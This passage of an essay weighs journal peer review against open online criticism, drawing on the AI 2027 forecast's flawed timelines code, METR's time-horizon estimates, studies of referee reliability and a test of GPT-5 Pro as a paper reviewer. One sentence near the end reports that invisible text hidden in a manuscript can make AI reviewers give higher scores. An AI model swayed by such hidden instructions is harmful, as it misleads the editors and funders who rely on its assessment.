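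AI 2027 had also received extensive informal review. Its authors said hundreds of people had commented on the text, but a team member later wrote that almost none of them had looked at the timelines supplement. The few forecasters the team asked to review the supplement mainly gave their own estimates for its parameters, and nobody raised titotal's objections. A referee assigned to the supplement would at least have had to read it, but might not have run the code with an absurd starting value.

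Cowen's call for formal modelling fits the episode less well. AI 2027 had a formal model, which titotal thought was too complicated for the data. But strangers were able to find the errors because the code was published. They could hardly have found them from a bare statement that 2027 seemed plausible.

The biggest weakness of open criticism is that it mostly goes to work that has already attracted attention. titotal had been "happy to dismiss this work" and wait for the predictions to fail, and looked at the code only because the scenario kept spreading, including in a video with millions of views. Zvi Mowshowitz cheerfully advised anyone who wants peer review to "Earn it with views." But by the time work has that many views, any persuasive mistake in it has already misled people. A dull report that only a few grantmakers read may never attract a critic, even if it moves a lot of money.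 Even within AI 2027, the team member regretted that critics had concentrated on the timelines model and mostly ignored the one that forecast how fast AI would improve afterwards, which seemed more important. Open criticism has no editor who can assign a referee to the neglected part.

### METR's estimated task times

Both sides in this dispute relied on METR's measurements. titotal thought METR's March 2025 study was decent, but warned that nobody had yet peer-reviewed or replicated it. In 2026 Yarrow Bouchard, who wants organisations to pay for expert reviews, objected that METR had only estimated how much time people would need for many of the long tasks, and had disclosed this late.

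Bouchard was right about the estimates. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long tasks more often have "guesstimated" human times. The complaint about lateness seems too harsh, because METR already acknowledged in its 2025 paper that its researchers had estimated the times for some tasks. But the problem grew as AI systems improved and the long tasks mattered more. By March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

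A reanalysis from late November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, suggests that this problem affects the trend less than the individual horizon measurements. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including those that METR had estimated, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but only METR has the data to test that.

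Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons that double quickly within the two-to-30-minute range could look like acceleration even if the systems were improving at a steady rate.

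Both checks are useful, but they came more than a year and a half after METR's paper. Open criticism can be fast, as it was with AI 2027, but nobody has to provide it by a set date.

### The forecast and its model in late 2026

In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so the central prediction is still open. The authors never thought that date was more likely than not. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. They called 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but didn't add a prominent note about this to the website until November 2025.

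Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew what horizon full automation would require and people disagreed so much about acceleration that their predictions differed vastly. titotal had made the point about acceleration 14 months earlier.

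On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. This is a more demanding milestone than a superhuman coder. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

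METR's own tests from the same month gave more mixed results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Time horizons were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

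The April 2025 forecast may therefore turn out to be roughly right about the date, but the model behind it would still be flawed. Its code contained an error that shifted the forecast by nine months, and the 10% was a guess. Corrections can even improve a model while moving its answer further from the truth. If superhuman coders do arrive in 2027, Lifland's original median of August 2027 will have been closer than the corrected one of November 2029. Critics can check a model's reasoning as soon as it is public, but they have to wait to learn whether its date was right.

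In their November post the authors again chose to publish first, saying that they wanted to get it out quickly, that the modelling might contain errors, and that they would love to be corrected. They also called for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier AI development. Outsiders can check the post's extrapolations, but they can't fully check the evidence that influenced the authors most, METR's study of Anthropic, because METR published it with heavy redactions.

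## What the evidence shows about referees and journals

Thorstad's argument depends on his claim that peer review works. Researchers have tested parts of that claim by comparing reviewers' scores with later results, sending the same paper to two sets of referees, and planting mistakes in manuscripts. None of these tests concerned research on existential risk, so applying their findings to the Carlsmith report or AI 2027 means extrapolating from medicine, economics and machine learning.

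### Scores and citations

One of the two studies Thorstad cites covers 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. It compares the score a review panel gave each proposal with what the grant later produced. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. These gaps remained between applicants with similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions, so the panels seem to have learnt something from the proposals that they wouldn't have learnt from a CV.

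The study leaves out the proposals that NIH turned down, and nobody knows what those would have produced. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a finding is true. People cite work because it is useful, but also because its author is famous or because they want to attack it.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants that panels had ranked in the top 20%, because NIH by then seldom funded anything lower. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If you picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no citations.

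The two results are compatible. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, but the standard deviation between grants was 574. Panels can therefore be right on average and still be nearly useless for predicting how one good proposal will do. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that reviewers may recognise the top 2% of proposals and the weak ones, but cannot rank those in between, where the cutoff for funding usually falls. Their success with the top 2% could partly reflect reputation, since established scientists tend to attract both good scores and citations.

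The other study is closer to what Thorstad needs because it concerns journals. The economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) looked at papers submitted to four top economics journals. The more strongly referees recommended a paper, the more citations it later received. But a good report also helps a paper get into a famous journal, where more people will see it, so some of the extra citations could come from publication itself.

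### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Turner's theorems, has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%.

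The overall disagreement rate can look low because most submissions are rejected, and it is easy to agree about those. The 2021 committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, but only 99 papers were on both lists, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If both had accepted 22.7% of submissions at random, they would have disagreed about 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35% of submissions. The actual disagreement rate was lower than that, but closer to it than to zero.

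The verdicts were still informative. A paper had a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it. Many of the disagreements were close calls. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if we don't count disagreements where a committee had marked its own verdict as borderline.

Disagreement between committees shows no clear sign of having grown since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to estimate how often two committees would disagree. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 were 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend. The true figure may be a little higher, because the method somewhat overstated reviewers' consistency when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

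Greater selectivity seems to make decisions more arbitrary. The two 2021 committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special prominence at the conference, but only three papers were chosen by both. This is a problem for relying on the most prestigious journals, since many philosophy journals reject more than 90% of submissions.

Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, later checked how its papers had fared. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they estimated that about half the variation in reviewers' scores was personal opinion that other reviewers didn't share. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between scores and citations seven years later. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, those with better scores did get more citations. They concluded that the process had been "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying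 good papers", which is roughly the pattern in the NIH data too.

In 2020 the philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright argued for abolishing peer review before publication. Authors would post their papers on a public server, as many physicists already do, and other researchers' responses would determine which papers mattered. Heesen and Bright thought the effects of this change would be good or neutral wherever they could be judged with reasonable confidence. The change would also have a precedent, since *The Lancet* did not adopt peer review until 1976.

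Jason Stanley's book *Knowledge and Practical Interests* became one of the most cited works in the four most prestigious philosophy journals, although three of the four had rejected the paper it grew out of. Critics of journals often cite this case, but it is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Leading journals get more excellent papers than they can print, so which of these they accept depends partly on luck, even if they keep out the bad ones. The referees also saw only a manuscript, while readers of the book had reason to take it more seriously because they knew that Oxford University Press had published it and that other philosophers found it worth arguing about. Stanley may also have improved the work as he turned it into a book.

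If that is right, a funder can treat acceptance by a good journal as decent evidence that a paper is competent, but should give very little weight to a rejection.

### Planted errors and revisions

Referees miss many of the serious mistakes in otherwise competent papers. Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. According to Ware (2008), in *Peer Review*, the 221 who responded spotted two errors on average. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

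Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. It used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found, on average, about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper.

Editors use more than one referee, which helps. If each referee has a one-in-three chance of noticing a given error, two will together find 9 × (1 − (2/3)²) = 5 of the nine, and three will find about six. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume that referees don't tend to notice the same obvious errors. Both trials used medical papers, and a gap in a philosophical argument may be easier or harder to see than a flaw in a clinical trial. The median reviewer in Ware's survey spent five hours on a paper, which leaves little time to look for bugs in code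 like AI 2027's.

Thorstad cites the same survey for what academics think of peer review. A group of publishers' associations paid for the survey, which covered 3,040 academics. Of those who answered, 93% disagreed that peer review is unnecessary and 83% thought there would be no control without it. These are the opinions of people who had built careers on the system, and about 90% of them also reviewed for it. Ware himself wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that peer review ensures quality, though he stressed that its effectiveness was unproven rather than disproven.

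The most useful answers are about the respondents' own papers. About 90% said that review had improved their last paper, and 64% said it had identified scientific errors. Authors may overrate a process that took them months of work, but they know what they changed. Their answers are consistent with the results from planted errors, since a referee who finds three mistakes out of nine still improves the paper.

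The Unjournal offers partial evidence on whether authors revise as much for reviewers who can't block publication. *Just Ask the Model* includes a tally of 57 of The Unjournal's evaluations. Sixteen papers received a formal reply from their authors, at least five showed clear evidence of substantial revision in response, and for seven more, the authors said they meant to update. These counts are minimums, and they can't fairly be compared directly with a survey that also counted better wording as an improvement. Still, they fit Thorstad's view that authors do more when an editor can insist.

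The evidence for his argument about anonymity is more mixed. In Ware's survey, 47% of reviewers said they would be less likely to review a paper if the author learnt their name. But Ware also describes studies in which revealing reviewers' names to authors made no difference to the quality of the reviews. Perhaps openness affects who agrees to review more than it softens their reviews. Similarly, when *Nature* tried open comments on submissions in 2006, few authors took part, and the few comments it received were often insubstantial. Forums about AI have plenty of people willing to comment, but specialists with a reputation in another field may be more reluctant.

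### Whether journals will consider the subject

Bad luck with referees tends to even out because an author can try another journal. Ware notes a widespread belief that almost any genuine academic manuscript will eventually be published if its author persists. But trying other journals would not even out the effect of a prejudice that most editors share. Relatedly, Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. Two committees can agree and both be wrong, and some variation between reviewers may protect an unpopular type of paper from rejection everywhere.

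One editor feared that Thorstad's critique of power-seeking arguments might lend those arguments legitimacy. This was at least partly an objection to the topic, so no revision could have met it. The case is worrying, but Thorstad is the only source for it, and other academic publishers have been more welcoming. *Philosophical Studies* accepted his paper on the singularity, and Oxford University Press accepted Carlsmith's chapter.

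The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has had mixed results with peer review. "Cheating Death in Damascus", which Soares wrote with the philosopher Ben Levinstein, appeared in a good philosophy journal. But it is about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, so an editor could publish it without taking a view on AI risk.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it, and in 2018 Schwarz explained his objections on his blog. Roughly, the theory tells you to choose as if you were settling what your decision procedure does everywhere, including in other people's predictions of you. It advises blackmail victims not to pay, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. One of Schwarz's objections was that this doesn't help someone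 who is already being blackmailed.

Defenders of the theory disagree with Schwarz about blackmail, but he took the theory seriously enough to argue with it in detail, as Thorstad says academics will do for people who submit papers. Other readers learnt of his objections only because he chose to post them.

### Delay, cost and AI reviewers

How long review takes depends heavily on the field. Authors in Ware's survey waited 80 days on average for the outcome of peer review, and editors put the time from submission to acceptance at about 130 days. Both were longest in the humanities and social sciences. The mathematician in *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* estimated at least six months, because referees get 60 to 90 days or more and miss deadlines, editors struggle to find suitable people, and there may be several rounds of revision.

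Journals need not be much slower than a forum at producing the first serious criticism, though they often are. AI 2027 had been public for almost exactly eighty days when titotal's critique appeared. Machine-learning conferences work to a fixed timetable. In 2021, NeurIPS closed submissions on 28 May, released the first reviews on 3 August and announced decisions on 28 September. Authors in many fields can post a preprint while they wait, so review doesn't have to keep urgent findings from anyone. But it does delay when a funder can say that specialists have checked the work, and four months is a long time for a forecast whose authors revise it every quarter.

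It is harder to say whether the result justifies the wait. In the same forum thread, a commenter said that several effective-altruist organisations had put considerable effort into peer review and been disappointed. Bouchard suspected that they just hadn't liked what the referees told them. The commenter denied this and blamed slowness and the difficulty of finding relevant experts. The commenter's example was "Cheating Death in Damascus", which they hesitantly recalled as having done the Institute little good. This is weak evidence about one paper, and prestige among philosophers can take years to build.

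Reviewers' lack of time is a bigger obstacle than money. The mathematician valued 10 to 15 hours of reviewing at $300 to $500, based on an academic salary. Journals usually get those hours free, because researchers feel they owe reviews in return for having their own work reviewed. The mathematician doubted that a fee would help much, since a busy expert might still not want to give up a weekend.

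Those experts are in short supply. Even in 2008, the most active reviewers in Ware's survey were doing 14 reviews a year and wanted to do no more than 13. By Huang's count, submissions to ICLR rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. AI now makes it easier to produce a polished manuscript, and according to *Just Ask the Model*, editors in some fields say submissions are growing faster than they can find reviewers. If effective-altruist organisations sent all their reports to journals, those reports would compete with many other submissions for reviewers.

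AI could also do some of the reviewing. *Just Ask the Model* tests this on 45 economics and social-science papers that paid experts had already evaluated for The Unjournal. GPT-5 Pro, by now an old model, received each paper with the experts' rating guidelines and had one attempt. The study measures how closely raters agreed in ranking the papers, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement between two human experts was 0.43. Agreement between GPT-5 Pro and one human was 0.44, after an adjustment because the study had compared the model with an average of several people. With so few papers, both figures are uncertain, but the model looked about as good as one more expert.

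That standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the experts didn't agree very closely with each other. GPT-5 Pro also rated papers about six points higher than the experts did on a 100-point scale, and gave less extreme ratings when they thought a paper was excellent or terrible, though the terrible papers are the ones a funder most wants to hear about. GPT-5 Pro's written criticisms covered nearly all the experts' main concerns on some papers and missed important ones on others. Other researchers have found that invisible text in a manuscript can make AI reviewers give higher scores. For these reasons the study recommends using AI to supplement human reviewers.

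Newer models may well do better, but economics papers are probably a favourable case for AI review. Much existential-risk research consists of philosophical argument, and AI systems were still worse than people at scoring it in METR's tests. But an AI review costs a few dollars and doesn't require an editor to find a willing expert. An organisation that can't wait six months for referees could at least get an AI review before publishing and fix any real mistakes it finds.
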